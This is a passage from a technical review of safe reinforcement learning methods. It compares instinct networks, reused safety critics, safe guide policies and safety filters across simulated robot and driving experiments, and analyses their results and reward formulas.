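The agent meta-trained without an instinct network is the most informative comparison, because the same genetic algorithm produced it under the same penalties. It had no more violations than MLIN, and with totals this small, the difference between 0.03 and 0.05 is not meaningful. So on this task, including violations in the fitness score was enough to make practice safe without an instinct network.

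The large difference is in the distance score, −11.3 against −3.9. The companion paper's claim that a standard meta-trained network "performs poorly" is therefore true of its navigation but not of its safety. The instinct network added the ability to reach the goals while staying out of the zones.

The other agent's scores had a spread of 10.4 around an average of −11.3, which gives some idea of how it failed. If it had learned to stay near the centre, every run would have scored close to −12.7, and even a mix of such runs and successful ones could not produce a spread that large. Some runs must have headed well away from the goal while others came close to it. The agent had learned to move safely, but a single update often sent it in the wrong direction.

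One plausible explanation is that an agent without an instinct network has a single noise level, so its easiest way to avoid a 10-point penalty may be to lower the noise everywhere. The practice episodes would then be so similar that the agent would learn little from them about which corner holds the goal. An instinct network avoids this problem by reducing the noise only near the zones. Grbic and Risi did not test this explanation directly, but comparing the noise levels that evolved in the two agents would be a simple way to check.

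When the evolution was repeated without no-go zones, the version without an instinct network learned the task quickly, and MLIN took longer. The simpler agent can evidently adapt to a hidden goal, but it struggled when it also had to avoid hazards. MLIN's slower progress also shows a drawback of its design. The genetic algorithm must find two networks that work together, and the extra one brings no benefit on a task without hazards.

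Grbic and Risi multiplied the simpler agent's policy output by 0.5, which matches the average suppression signal of an instinct network at the start of evolution. This made the agent perform significantly better, but it also halved the robot's top speed, which lowers its best possible score on an empty floor from −1.1 to about −2.5. That 1.4-point loss explains little of the 7.4-point gap.

The number of weights is a more serious difference. The instinct network is about as large as the part of the task policy that chooses actions, so the MLIN agent has roughly twice as many weights for producing a move. Half of them also stay fixed during practice, which might make learning more stable. None of the five agents had a larger policy without a suppression signal, or a second frozen network that only added its action to the policy's, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of suppressing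 actions from that of having more weights or keeping some of them fixed.

The number of independent runs is also small. The learning curves average five evolutionary runs per method, and MLIN's average was better when hazards were present. The 20 repetitions in the table appear to be repeated tests of evolved agents rather than 20 separate evolutions. They measure how much random noise affects adaptation, but they give little evidence of how often the genetic algorithm would produce an equally good agent.

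### How the instinct network depends on its policy

The two agents with a part removed show how MLIN divides the work. Four of the violation counts fit into a small grid:

| | No instinct network | Evolved instinct network |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 75.9 | 33.4 |
| Evolved policy | 8.6 | 0.05 |

Replacing a random policy with the evolved one cuts violations by 89% without an instinct network, while adding the evolved instinct network to a random policy cuts them by only 56%. Much of the caution is therefore in the task policy's initial weights and noise level, which are the part of the agent that adaptation can change.

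The evolved policy and instinct network have also adapted to each other, and they work far better together than their separate effects would suggest. If each reduced violations by the same proportion with or without the other, the complete agent would have about 3.8 violations (8.6 × 33.4 / 75.9), but it had 0.05.

With a random policy, the instinct network prevents more than half of the violations, but 33.4 remain, over 600 times as many as with the policy it evolved with. These counts support a weaker claim than Grbic and Risi's conclusion, drawn from the agent's paths, that the network can by itself steer a random policy away from hazards.

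Pilly (2022), in *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)*, the final report of the project that funded this work, explains that the instinct network did not need the proposed action as an input because it had evolved to account for how its policy behaves around hazards. The network therefore returns the same suppression signal and instinct action in a given state, whatever the policy proposes.

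A calculation shows why this matters. Take the earlier case of a robot 0.03 units to the left of a no-go zone, with an instinct action whose first component is −0.05. If the policy proposes a rightward move of $p$, the robot stays out as long as

$$s\,p + (1 - s)(-0.05) \le 0.03, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \le \frac{0.08}{p + 0.05}$$

for any $p$ above −0.05. A policy that never proposes more than 0.03 here is safe even with a signal of 1. If the instinct network evolved with such a policy, a signal of 1 in this state would never have cost it any fitness. Now replace the policy with one that proposes 0.08. The limit is then the 0.62 found earlier, but the signal is still 1, and the robot walks into the zone.

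A more cautious instinct network could protect against any policy. If proposals, including their noise, never exceed 0.1, a signal of 0.53 is low enough for all of them. Even at the very edge of a zone, a signal of 0.5 and an instinct action of −0.1 would hold back the strongest proposal. The blending formula therefore allows protection that doesn't depend on the policy, but MLIN's fitness score doesn't reward it because the genetic algorithm never tests an instinct network with an unfamiliar policy. Such protection may even lower a genome's score, since stronger suppression leaves the policy less room to move and learn.

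The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues check each proposed action, so they protect any task policy to the same degree. An MLIN instinct network is separate in that learning doesn't change its weights, but its protection can still change as the policy does. For this reason, *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, the successor that trains the module on a single task, includes the proposed action among the instinct network's inputs.

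Because of the same dependence, the instinct network may protect the agent less well after longer learning. During evolution, it acts on the initial policy with noise and on policies that have had one update. Grbic and Risi's test also stops after one update. PPO keeps that update small, which helps the policy stay close to the one the instinct network evolved with. Over hundreds of updates, the policy could move much further away. The 33.4 violations with a random policy indicate how much protection might remain after a very large change, although a policy that had learned under an instinct network would probably be less reckless than a random one. Counting violations after 1, 10 and 100 updates would test more directly whether a frozen module preserves safety during adaptation.

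### Safety and task skill in the same network

Removing the instinct network led to more violations and worsened the distance score from −3.9 to −8.2, so the network also helps the robot reach its goal. If it had only blocked dangerous moves, removing it should have left the policy free to take shorter routes, though with more violations.

Grbic and Risi's map of the instinct actions helps explain this. Over the generations, the action that the instinct network adds to the policy's own grew larger. Near the zones, it changes direction to lead the robot away from them. The evolved agent avoids hazards by redirecting its policy's moves, not by suppressing the policy completely. The policy has evolved to rely on this redirection, so without the added action its moves no longer take the robot where they used to.

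The fitness score rewards the policy and instinct network together for return as well as for avoiding violations, so it doesn't confine the instinct network to safety. If the instinct network's frozen weights can store part of a successful route, a genome that stores it there scores just as well. This is a disadvantage for a designer who wants to inspect or reuse the instinct network, because some of its output reflects the old tasks rather than hazards. On new tasks with different goals, that output could push the robot the wrong way.

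### No new goals or hazards in the test

Grbic and Risi tested their agents on the same four goals they used in meta-training, where the genetic algorithm scored every genome on all four. The no-go zones also stayed in the same places throughout. When they write that an agent adapts to a "new" goal, they mean that its policy starts with no information about which of the four goals is active and has to learn this from the reward.

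This is still adaptation, since no fixed policy could go to all four corners. But it is much easier than learning an unfamiliar task, because a single update only has to select one of four behaviours that have already evolved. Finn and colleagues' version of the flat floor placed goals at random points, which requires a more general ability to adapt.

The fixed hazards matter even more for the instinct network because one of its inputs is the robot's position. When the zones never move, position alone determines where it is dangerous to go. The genetic algorithm could therefore produce a network that has memorised the zones' locations and ignores the range-finders. Such a network would pass every test in the paper. If someone moved a zone by half its width, the network would still keep the robot out of the old location but let it enter the newly hazardous area. A network that relied on the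 range-finders would do much better, but the published results can't distinguish between the two.

Removing the coordinates from the instinct network's input would prevent it from using a map of the hazard zones, and moving the zones between generations would make such a map useless. Either change would make success on an unseen layout more likely, and a test on such a layout would show whether the network had learned to recognize hazards from nearby. The experiment shows that evolution can produce a pair of networks that learn safely on the tasks they evolved for, but it provides no evidence about other tasks or hazards.

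### An instinct network in a driving simulator

The project that funded MLIN later put an instinct network into a larger system for lifelong learning, in which an agent should learn a sequence of tasks without forgetting any of them. Pilly describes how the team tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. It had to drive a car in the correct lane, a motorcycle in the correct lane and a motorcycle in the opposite lane, each in dry and rainy weather.

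The instinct network first learned from an agent that drove aggressively and so produced many collisions to learn from. This is closer to the successor's method than to MLIN's evolution, because the network learned from a deliberately dangerous policy, not the one it would later protect.

The tasks also illustrate why hazards must be common to all of them. Pilly explains the instinct network using opposite lanes as an example of something a self-driving car should avoid, but one of the tasks was to drive in the opposite lane. An instinct network that had learned to keep out of that lane would have made the task impossible. Collisions are a better choice of hazard because they are undesirable in all three tasks.

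The driving results don't show whether the instinct network helped. The team added it at the same time as two other components, bringing the total from eight to eleven. When the system learned four tasks in random order, the larger version did not differ significantly from the smaller one. When the system alternated between two tasks, the larger version transferred more of what it had learned to new tasks, and its performance relative to networks trained on a single task was 1.74, up from 0.97, but any of the three additions could be responsible. In the later experiments that Pilly describes, the team switched off other components to measure their effects, but not the instinct network. The main measures also concerned learning and forgetting. Collisions lowered the reward and ended the episode, but the comparisons did not count them separately.

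According to Pilly's summary, the instinct network had about 10,000 times fewer safety violations than an ordinary PPO agent. That figure comes from the successor's tests in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, not from tests of the evolved networks on the flat floor.

The teams in the project's final evaluation, which used a set of small grid worlds, agreed not to train anything before deployment. Pilly's team therefore left out the instinct network, even though some tasks included lava and moving obstacles.

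## Protective modules trained once and reused without meta-learning

MLIN needs its computationally intensive genetic algorithm because it evolves an instinct network and a task policy together. A designer who only wants the protection could try the simpler approach of training a protective module once, in a setting where violations do no harm, then freezing it and attaching it to whatever policy has to learn next.

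In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi train an instinct network on one task without meta-learning, then use it to protect a policy with random weights on another. They call the method instinct-regulated reinforcement learning (IR²L). MLIN's network had prevented only slightly more than half of the violations when paired with a random policy.

### Two phases of pre-training

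The experiments use Safety Gym, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses Safety Gym's successor, Safety Gymnasium. A small robot drives forwards or backwards and turns. It has a separate ring of 16 range-finders for each type of object, such as hazards or goals. In the Goal task, it must reach a green cylinder, which moves to a new random place each time the robot gets there. Hazards are circular zones that the robot can drive through, and each step inside one is a violation. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

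In the first phase, a policy learns the Goal task on a floor without hazards, so it becomes good at heading for the cylinder but does not learn to avoid anything. Grbic and Risi then freeze this policy and add 24 hazards in a five-by-five grid, with a gap in the middle where the robot starts.

In the second phase, an instinct network starts with random weights and learns to keep the robot out of the hazards. The frozen policy drives straight through them, which gives the network many violations to learn from. Only the instinct network's outputs contain noise in this phase. On later tasks, the new policy explores with noise, and the frozen instinct network acts without it.

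The second phase lasts 300 epochs, each a batch of 215 episodes followed by an update. This takes about 65 million steps, as many as MLIN's genetic algorithm would use in 17 generations. The saving comes from having one network learn from all of those steps, not from a short pre-training phase. MLIN spreads its steps over hundreds of candidates, most of which it discards.

Unlike MLIN's, IR²L's instinct network also receives the policy's proposed action as input, because it must work with a policy that did not exist during its training and with hazards in different places. It can then leave a safe action unchanged and suppress a dangerous one in the same state.

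In a smaller change, a single suppression signal $m$ now covers the whole action, so the executed action always lies on the straight line between the policy's action and the instinct action. This fixes the earlier problem with the diagonal boundary, but not the problem that arises when the two actions would pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

### The instinct network's reward

In the second phase, the instinct network's reward on each step is

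$$r_{\text{instinct}} = (1 - hH)\, m\, r\, D.$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. The task reward $r$ is how much closer the robot got to the goal on that step, so it is negative when the robot moves away. $H$ sets the penalty for a violation, and $D$ scales the whole reward. Grbic and Risi searched over both values and found that $H = 100$ and $D = 15$ worked best.

Suppose the robot's distance to the goal changes by 0.01 units in one step. The formula then gives the following rewards:

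| Step | Policy in full control ($m = 1$) | Mostly suppressed ($m = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, moving towards the goal | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Safe, moving away from the goal | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| In a hazard, moving towards the goal | −14.85 | −2.97 |
| In a hazard, moving away from the goal | +14.85 | +2.97 |

The first row discourages the network from blocking everything. On safe ground, its reward is highest when it lets the policy's action through in full and zero when it takes complete control. The third row encourages caution, because the penalty for progress through a hazard is 99 times the reward for the same progress on safe ground.

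The last row shows a flaw in the reward formula. When the robot is in a hazard and moving away from the goal, $1 - hH$ and $r$ are both negative, so their product is positive and the network receives a large reward for a violation. Grbic and Risi write that a collision makes the overall reward negative if $H$ is above 1, but under their formula this is true only while the robot is approaching the goal.

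The formula has two more odd consequences. If $m$ stays constant, the terms for steps towards the goal and steps away from it cancel out, so a robot that enters a hazard and leaves it at the same distance from the goal incurs almost no penalty, however many violations it commits inside. And when $m$ is 0, a violation incurs no penalty whichever way the robot moves.

The flaw probably had little effect in pre-training, because the frozen policy nearly always drives the robot towards the goal. To collect the misplaced reward, the instinct network would have to override the policy and reverse the robot. If both actions are equally strong, that requires an $m$ below one half, which also shrinks the reward. Subtracting the penalty, as in $m\,r\,D - hH$, would remove the problem.

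### From one task to two others

Grbic and Risi tested the frozen instinct network on two new tasks. In Buttons, the robot must press the correct one of four buttons, and a different button becomes correct after each press. Eight hazards appear in random positions at the start of every episode. In Push, the robot must get through a dense grid of 20 hazards and then push a box to a goal on the other side. In the original Safety Gym, buttons and goals share a set of range-finders, so a policy that could already drive to the goal cylinder would have solved Buttons straight away. Grbic and Risi therefore gave buttons and goals separate range-finders.

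Grbic and Risi compared IR²L with two agents that had no instinct network. One started from random weights, and the other had first learned the Goal task with hazards present. All three agents received the task reward minus a penalty for each violation, and Grbic and Risi chose its size to suit the two agents without an instinct network. Each agent trained for 300 epochs, or about 64,500 episodes, and they ran the experiment ten times on each task.

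On Buttons, the median IR²L run had 608 violations, or about one per 106 episodes. The agent with random weights had the most violations. Pre-training on Goal cut the number considerably, but it stayed well above IR²L's. In Safety Gym's own benchmark, which used a different version of Buttons, learners with a cost constraint averaged about 25 violations per episode.

On Push, IR²L avoided the hazards almost completely. The other two agents had large spikes in violations during training, and their totals over the ten runs were again substantially higher.

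IR²L lost little task return. Grbic and Risi ran 50 test episodes per task and left violations out of the score. On Buttons, IR²L earned slightly less than the others because the robot moved more carefully. Some of its dips in reward there may have occurred because hazards blocked the way to the correct button and left the robot unable to move. On Push, its median was similar to the others', though the pre-trained agent did better in some episodes, probably because it could already drive to a goal.

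These results settle two doubts about the evolved instinct network. The hazards in Buttons moved every episode, so a memorised map of the training grid would have been useless, and IR²L's network must have learned to recognise hazards from its range-finders. Its protection also lasted through 300 epochs of learning, while the test of MLIN stopped after one update. Training on a single task was enough to achieve both results. However, Grbic and Risi did not run MLIN on Buttons or Push, so an outer loop might still have produced a better module. The robot, its sensors and the kind of hazard also stayed the same throughout.

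Freezing can have drawbacks even when the tasks are this similar. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many steps away the next violation is, and gave its prediction to the task policy as an extra input. The network is not a protective module because it cannot veto an action, but they tested its transfer in the opposite direction, from Safety Gym's Buttons task to its Goal task.

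With its weights frozen, the transferred network helped a new policy learn faster and meet its cost limit sooner. A network trained on the Goal task from the start gave better final results, which Mani and colleagues attribute to the different distribution of hazards in the two tasks. The gap closed when they let the transferred network keep learning. IR²L's frozen network may have a similar gap, and training a second instinct network directly on Buttons would show whether it does.

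### A safety critic from an easier task

Safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, reuses a safety critic. A task policy and the critic first train together on an easier version of the task, where failures are acceptable. The policy then continues training on the harder target task, while the critic is frozen and masks any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

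The critic's training data has to include failures, but a critic trained on reckless behaviour will overestimate the danger of careful actions, because reckless actions follow them in the data. Suppose the robot takes a harmless step and the risk at the next step is 0.5 under a random policy but 0.05 under a careful one. With the default discount factor of 0.7, the critic's targets for the harmless step are 0.35 and 0.035. The default threshold is 0.1, so the critic would block the step if trained on the random policy but allow it if trained on the careful one.

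Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's data with a policy that the critic already restricts. During pre-training, this policy favours actions just below the threshold, so that the critic learns where the boundary is. Their implementation departs from the theory by sampling the next action from the unrestricted policy when it computes a target, because early in training the critic overestimates risk so much that it would reject most safe actions.

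With these default settings, the critic blocks an action that makes a fall certain in six steps but not one that makes it certain in seven.

On the target task, the agent samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold and picks from the rest. If none are left, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Such an action usually steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode. The policy's training objective also includes the critic's risk estimate, with a weight that adjusts during learning, so the policy gradually learns to propose actions within the threshold.

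Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems:

- **Navigation.** An agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. It fell in only about 1% of the time during learning.
- **Walking.** A four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait. An agent with the same pre-training but no safety critic fell about three times as often.
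- **Cube rotation.** A five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube by a quarter turn and then had to manage one and a half times as much. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the agent without a critic earned a higher return.

In the walking test, the critic also made learning faster and steadier, because a fall ends the episode and cuts off the reward. In another test, the target task kept the original speed but raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25%, and SQRL still transferred. The critic can therefore work despite a modest change in dynamics, although it cannot measure one.

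The threshold gives some control over how cautious the agent is. With a threshold of 0.05, the navigating agent walked around the lava, and with 0.2 it took the bridge. Srinivasan and colleagues tune the threshold and discount during pre-training because testing values on the target task would be unsafe.

They also prove that every policy the agent uses while learning keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that pre-training covered every state and action the agent will meet, and that a safe action always exists. It also assumes that no action has a small but nonzero chance of leading directly to failure. A new task is most likely to break the coverage assumption, since a robot that walks faster than before enters states that pre-training did not cover.

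SQRL shows that a critic trained on one task can protect a policy as it learns a harder version of that task. This is a smaller transfer than IR²L's because the target task closely resembles the training task and the policy starts with weights that are already fairly safe. None of the three tests paired the critic with a randomly initialized policy or with a task that has a different kind of goal.

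### A guide that fades as the policy learns

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) reuses an entire policy, called a safe guide. The guide learns in a simulator that provides costs but no task reward. Its training rewards it for the distance it moves on each step and for varying its actions, while keeping its expected cost within a budget. Without these rewards, it could stay within the budget by standing still, which would not help exploration. Designers can reuse the guide for many tasks because its training did not depend on any of them.

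On the target task, a new task policy is trained from scratch, and the guide affects it in two ways. The first is a takeover rule. The task policy controls the robot at the start of each episode, and the guide takes over after the first violation and keeps control until the episode ends. The guide takes over less often as the task policy becomes safer.

The guide's second influence is through the reward. The task policy learns from

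$$r + \beta \log \pi_g(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_g(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the guide would have chosen the action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. The logarithms are about −0.7 and −4.6. With $\beta = 1$, the unfamiliar action needs to earn 3.9 points more to be worth taking. With $\beta = 0.1$, it needs only 0.39. The learning algorithm already uses $\beta$ as its adjustable penalty weight for costs, so the pull towards the guide weakens once the task policy is within budget.

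Yang and colleagues prove that the guide stays within budget on the target task if the target's budget is at least as large as the training budget and any states that look the same to the guide have the same future costs. The second condition would fail if the target task introduced a hazard that the guide's sensors don't detect. The proof covers the guide acting alone, not an episode that begins with an untrained task policy.

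The experiments used three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the hardest task, eight hazards, a fragile vase and the goal changed position between episodes. Only the safe guide with the takeover rule and a competing method whose expert had already learned the target task kept their average safety cost within the limit throughout training. The task policy trained with the guide could eventually act safely on its own, but the competing method's task policy was unsafe without its expert.

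In the simplest task, Yang and colleagues also tested each part separately. Without takeovers, the task policy exceeded the budget early in training. When the guide chose every action, training was safe but the task policy never learned a good, safe solution. A schedule that handed over control at a fixed rate failed to keep training safe in the two harder tasks.

Their method suits only hazards that an agent can touch without serious harm, because the guide takes over after a violation, and the budgets allowed 5, 8 and 25 violations per episode. The protection is also separate from the task policy only at first. By the end of training, the policy has learned to behave cautiously without the guide, and learning another task could erase that behavior from its weights. The guide stays unchanged, so it can protect the next policy from the start.

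Yang and colleagues found that ordinary pre-training brought no safety benefit on the new task, but it clearly reduced violations in Grbic and Risi's experiments. The training reward may explain the difference. Grbic and Risi pre-trained their agent to reach goals while avoiding hazards, which was similar to its later task. Yang and colleagues pre-trained theirs to cover as much distance as possible, and its reward estimates were wrong for the new task. In both studies, adding a separate module worked better than pre-training alone.

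A warning signal, rather than a violation, can trigger the takeover. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to simulated motorway lane changes. The cost rises when the gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds of travel. At 25 metres per second the safe gap is 30 metres, so a gap of 24 metres has a cost of 0.2. The teacher, the paper's version of the guide, takes over when the cost passes a threshold, which can happen well before a crash. Compared with a standard constrained learner, the method cut the proportion of runs with crashes by 75% and raised average speed by 6.9%.

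During training, the threshold rises if the teacher has recently controlled the car on a smaller share of steps than a chosen reference rate, and falls otherwise. Huang and colleagues treat rare takeovers as a sign that the task policy has become safer. But a higher threshold also makes takeovers rarer, which raises the threshold again. If the policy has stopped improving, the rule therefore pushes the threshold towards its maximum or down to zero. The choice of maximum matters for safety because it limits how far the threshold can rise.

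*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* gives the agent a fallback policy from the first step and switches to it before the safety budget runs out. In five simulated tasks, the fallback had been trained under the wrong dynamics, but the agent still met its safety constraints throughout learning under the correct ones. On real hardware, the agent eventually earned roughly twice the fallback's reward, again without violating the constraint. A reused policy can evidently help even when its training environment was inaccurate, provided the switching rule allows for errors.

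### One filter for several robots

IR²L, SQRL and the safe guide each keep the robot's body unchanged. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, trained a single safety filter on five tasks with four two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth robot. A new body changes which actions are safe. When two robots move their hands along the same path, one can hit an obstacle with its elbow while the other does not.

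The filter handles different bodies by representing a robot as a list with one entry per moving link. Each entry includes the link's position, orientation and speed, and the filter relates it to nearby parts of the scene. The same network weights process every entry, so the list can have any length. The filter outputs a movement for each joint, which lets it control arms with six or seven joints.

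Its safety critic estimates a distance where SQRL's estimates a probability. Let $h(s)$ be the current gap between the robot and the obstacle, with negative values for an overlap. The value of a state is the smallest gap that will occur if the robot behaves as safely as possible from then on:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. If the gap is 5 centimetres now and will shrink to 2 at best, the value is 2. If the best possible behaviour still ends in an overlap of 1 centimetre, the value is −1, even though the robot hasn't touched anything yet. The filter lets an action through if the critic's estimate for it is zero or more. Otherwise, a learned safe policy moves the arms for that step.

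The five tasks included stacking blocks and putting bread in a basket. Tabbara and colleagues placed the same drink carton in the robot's path each time and used a motion planner that ignored it. They trained five filters, each with a different robot left out, and ran 50 episodes for every pairing of task and robot. The table gives percentages of episodes, averaged over the tasks.

| Robot | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, robot included in training | Collisions, robot left out | Task success, no filter | Task success, robot left out |
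|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 29.2 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 40.4 | 45.2 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 30.0 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 29.4 |

With unfamiliar robots, collision frequency fell in 19 of the 25 task-robot pairings, rose in five and did not change in one. The Franka-Panda was the hardest test because its arms have seven joints and the filter had trained only on arms with six. Its collisions still became slightly less frequent, and it completed more tasks.

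Aloha-AgileX is not a good example of successful protection, though the averages don't show this. Its collisions fell by a third, but it almost stopped completing tasks. Including it in training cut its collisions much further, to 13.3%, but its success rate was only 2.2%.

Variety in the training data seems to help. Unfamiliar robots collided in 54.4% of episodes when using filters trained on a single robot, compared with 49.8% when using filters trained on four. This difference is small compared with the variation between robots, and the filters trained on four robots also started with four times as much recorded data.

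CrossSafe tests reuse more broadly than IR²L because it applies the filter to a new robot body. It is narrower in other respects, since the filter had already trained on all five tasks and the same obstacle. The planner never learned anything, so the experiment doesn't test whether the filter can protect a policy while it explores. The filter also relies on a frozen, pre-trained vision and robot model whose training data may have included the "unfamiliar" robots.

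Piper is the only robot whose average collision rate rose. The increase was 11 collisions in 250 episodes with a single trained filter, so it may be due to chance. Still, the filter gave Piper no measurable protection, while filters that had trained on Piper lowered its rate to 29.3%. A filter could therefore protect Piper, but this one did not learn how from the other four robots' data. Meta-training would aim to close this gap by preparing the filter to adjust after a few trials on the new robot.

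## Meta-learned safety critics that are retuned in each new environment

A frozen module can fail in a new environment even when every hazard stays where it was. Suppose the robot on the flat floor has a no-go zone 0.03 units to its right, and its module allows rightward moves of up to 0.03. The robot then gets new wheels that carry it 50% farther than commanded. A command of 0.03 now moves it 0.045 units, into the zone, and the largest safe command has fallen to 0.02. A frozen module that receives only the robot's position and range-finder readings has no information about the new wheels, so it still allows commands of up to 0.03.

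The alternative to freezing the module is to *retune* it, or train it further on data from the new environment. This gives up the main advantage of freezing, which is that learning cannot change the module's rule.

### A fixed filter on surfaces with different grip

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs at least 22 metres to stop on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.92, and at least 51 metres if the coefficient is 0.4. A safety filter built for 0.92 would brake far too late on the slippery surface. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure on a simulated racing car whose controller left the track on every run without a filter. A filter built for a coefficient of 0.92 ran 30 times at each of six levels of grip.

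| True friction coefficient | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that left the track | 100% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 57% | 53% |

Filters rebuilt for each level of grip had no violations at any of them.

The fixed filter also failed when the car had more grip than the filter assumed. Sahin and colleagues explain that a filter that underestimates the grip intervenes as though grip were scarce, and its overcautious commands can take the car off the track. They also tested a filter that receives the friction coefficient as an input by giving it the wrong value. An error of about 0.1 caused no violations. At a true value of 0.92, an error of 0.2 caused violations in about 40% of runs and an error of 0.3 in roughly 90%. On a more slippery surface, with a true value of 0.72, overestimating the grip by 0.2 caused violations in 73% of runs, compared with 17% when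 the filter underestimated it by the same amount.

A frozen module can evidently tolerate a small change in dynamics, as SQRL's critic did when the friction under a walking robot's feet rose. But if the change is large enough, the module's protection can collapse quickly, and designing it to be more cautious does not reliably prevent this.

### Three phases of training

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) meta-trains a safety critic so that a little data from a new environment is enough to retune it. The environments have the same states, actions and definition of an unsafe state, and differ only in their dynamics.

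The first phase uses recorded steps from several training environments. Let $\psi$ be the critic's weights, $D_j$ the data from environment $j$, and $L(\psi, D_j)$ the safety critic's loss from Recovery RL, averaged over that data. The inner loop takes one step towards a critic for environment $j$:

$$\psi_j' = \psi - \alpha_1 \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_j).$$

The outer loop looks for starting weights that give a low loss after this step:

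$$\min_\psi \sum_j L(\psi_j', D_j).$$

This is the MAML objective with a critic in place of a policy. The inner step uses recorded data, so it doesn't require the noisy episodes that MAML runs to train a policy. Each outer update uses five datasets, and the phase lasts 10,000 updates, or 15,000 for the legged robots.

In the second phase, the critic trains on a small dataset recorded in the new environment, for 500 gradient steps or 100 in the simpler navigation tests. The same data train a recovery policy, which is not meta-trained. As in Recovery RL, this policy learns to choose actions that lower the critic's estimate.

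In the third phase, a task policy learns in the new environment under Recovery RL's switching rule, with a risk threshold of 0.1 in three of the five tests and 0.3 in the other two. All three networks keep learning, so the critic is no longer fixed. Because its loss still contains no reward, the task policy cannot lower the critic's estimates simply by earning more reward, but it can influence them through the states it visits.

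In the published pseudocode, when the recovery policy overrides a proposed action, the critic's dataset stores the proposed action with the state that the recovery action reached. Implemented as written, this would teach the critic that dangerous actions have safe results. Recovery RL relabels actions this way in the task policy's data, so the two datasets may be swapped in the pseudocode.

### A pessimistic start

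MESA's training data come from random policies and half-trained agents. Its critic therefore estimates the risk of each action as if clumsy behaviour will follow, and at first it overestimates the risk of careful actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues took care to avoid this pessimism because their critic stayed frozen on the target task and could not unlearn it. Luo and colleagues welcome it as a starting point, since it makes the agent most cautious when its task policy is least competent, and the caution fades as the critic learns from the policy's actual behaviour.

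The paper attributes the pessimism to datasets that "largely consist of constraint violations", but by its own counts only 3.5% to 28% of the steps in the training datasets are unsafe. A better explanation is the clumsy behaviour of the agents that produced the data. This also means the pessimism is not guaranteed, because if the new environment is much less forgiving than the training environments, even risk estimates based on clumsy behaviour could be too low.

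### Five simulated tests

In all five tests, the agent cannot directly observe what has changed. In two of them, it steers a point around walls, and the point responds differently to commands in each environment. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole whose length varies. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner and Ant is a four-legged one, and each environment disables a different joint. In the table, a step counts as unsafe if the point hits a wall, the pole falls below the rail or off it, or HalfCheetah's head or Ant's torso touches the floor.

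| Test | Training environments | Steps in each training dataset (unsafe) | Steps from the new environment (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 (680) | About 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 (1,200) | About 200 (36) |
| Cartpole | 20 | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | 3 | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

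MESA reduced violations in the new environments by up to half compared with earlier methods, and learned the tasks about as well. The advantage was clearest on HalfCheetah and Ant. The results are averages over five random seeds. The violation counts cover only the third phase, so they leave out the unsafe steps in the last column.

One of the rival methods was CARL, from *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020). It learns a model of the dynamics in sandbox environments, where safety does not matter, and then plans cautiously in the target environment. CARL did best in Navigation 1 but made little progress in Navigation 2. With the legged robots it mostly avoided violations, but it also made little progress at running, so the robots had few chances to fall.

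Luo and colleagues also varied the amount of data from the new HalfCheetah environment. A quarter of the original dataset, or 10 episodes, worked nearly as well as all 40. Performance declined with an eighth of the data and declined further with a sixteenth.

In another HalfCheetah test, joints in the new environment kept 50% to 95% of their power, whereas the training data contained only complete failures. MESA again had fewer violations and better task performance than a critic trained on pooled data. The weakened joints fell between the healthy and disabled joints in the training data, where each robot had only some joints disabled, although Luo and colleagues present this as a larger change in dynamics than in the main test. Cartpole tests extrapolation more directly, because the training poles were 0.4 to 0.8 units long and the new one was 1 unit long. MESA did only about as well as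 the alternatives on that test.

### Meta-learned and pooled critics

The pooled critic is the most informative comparison because it learned from the same recordings as the meta-learned critic. It trained on all of them together, without an inner loop to prepare it for retuning, then took the same number of gradient steps on data from the new environment and used the same switching rule.

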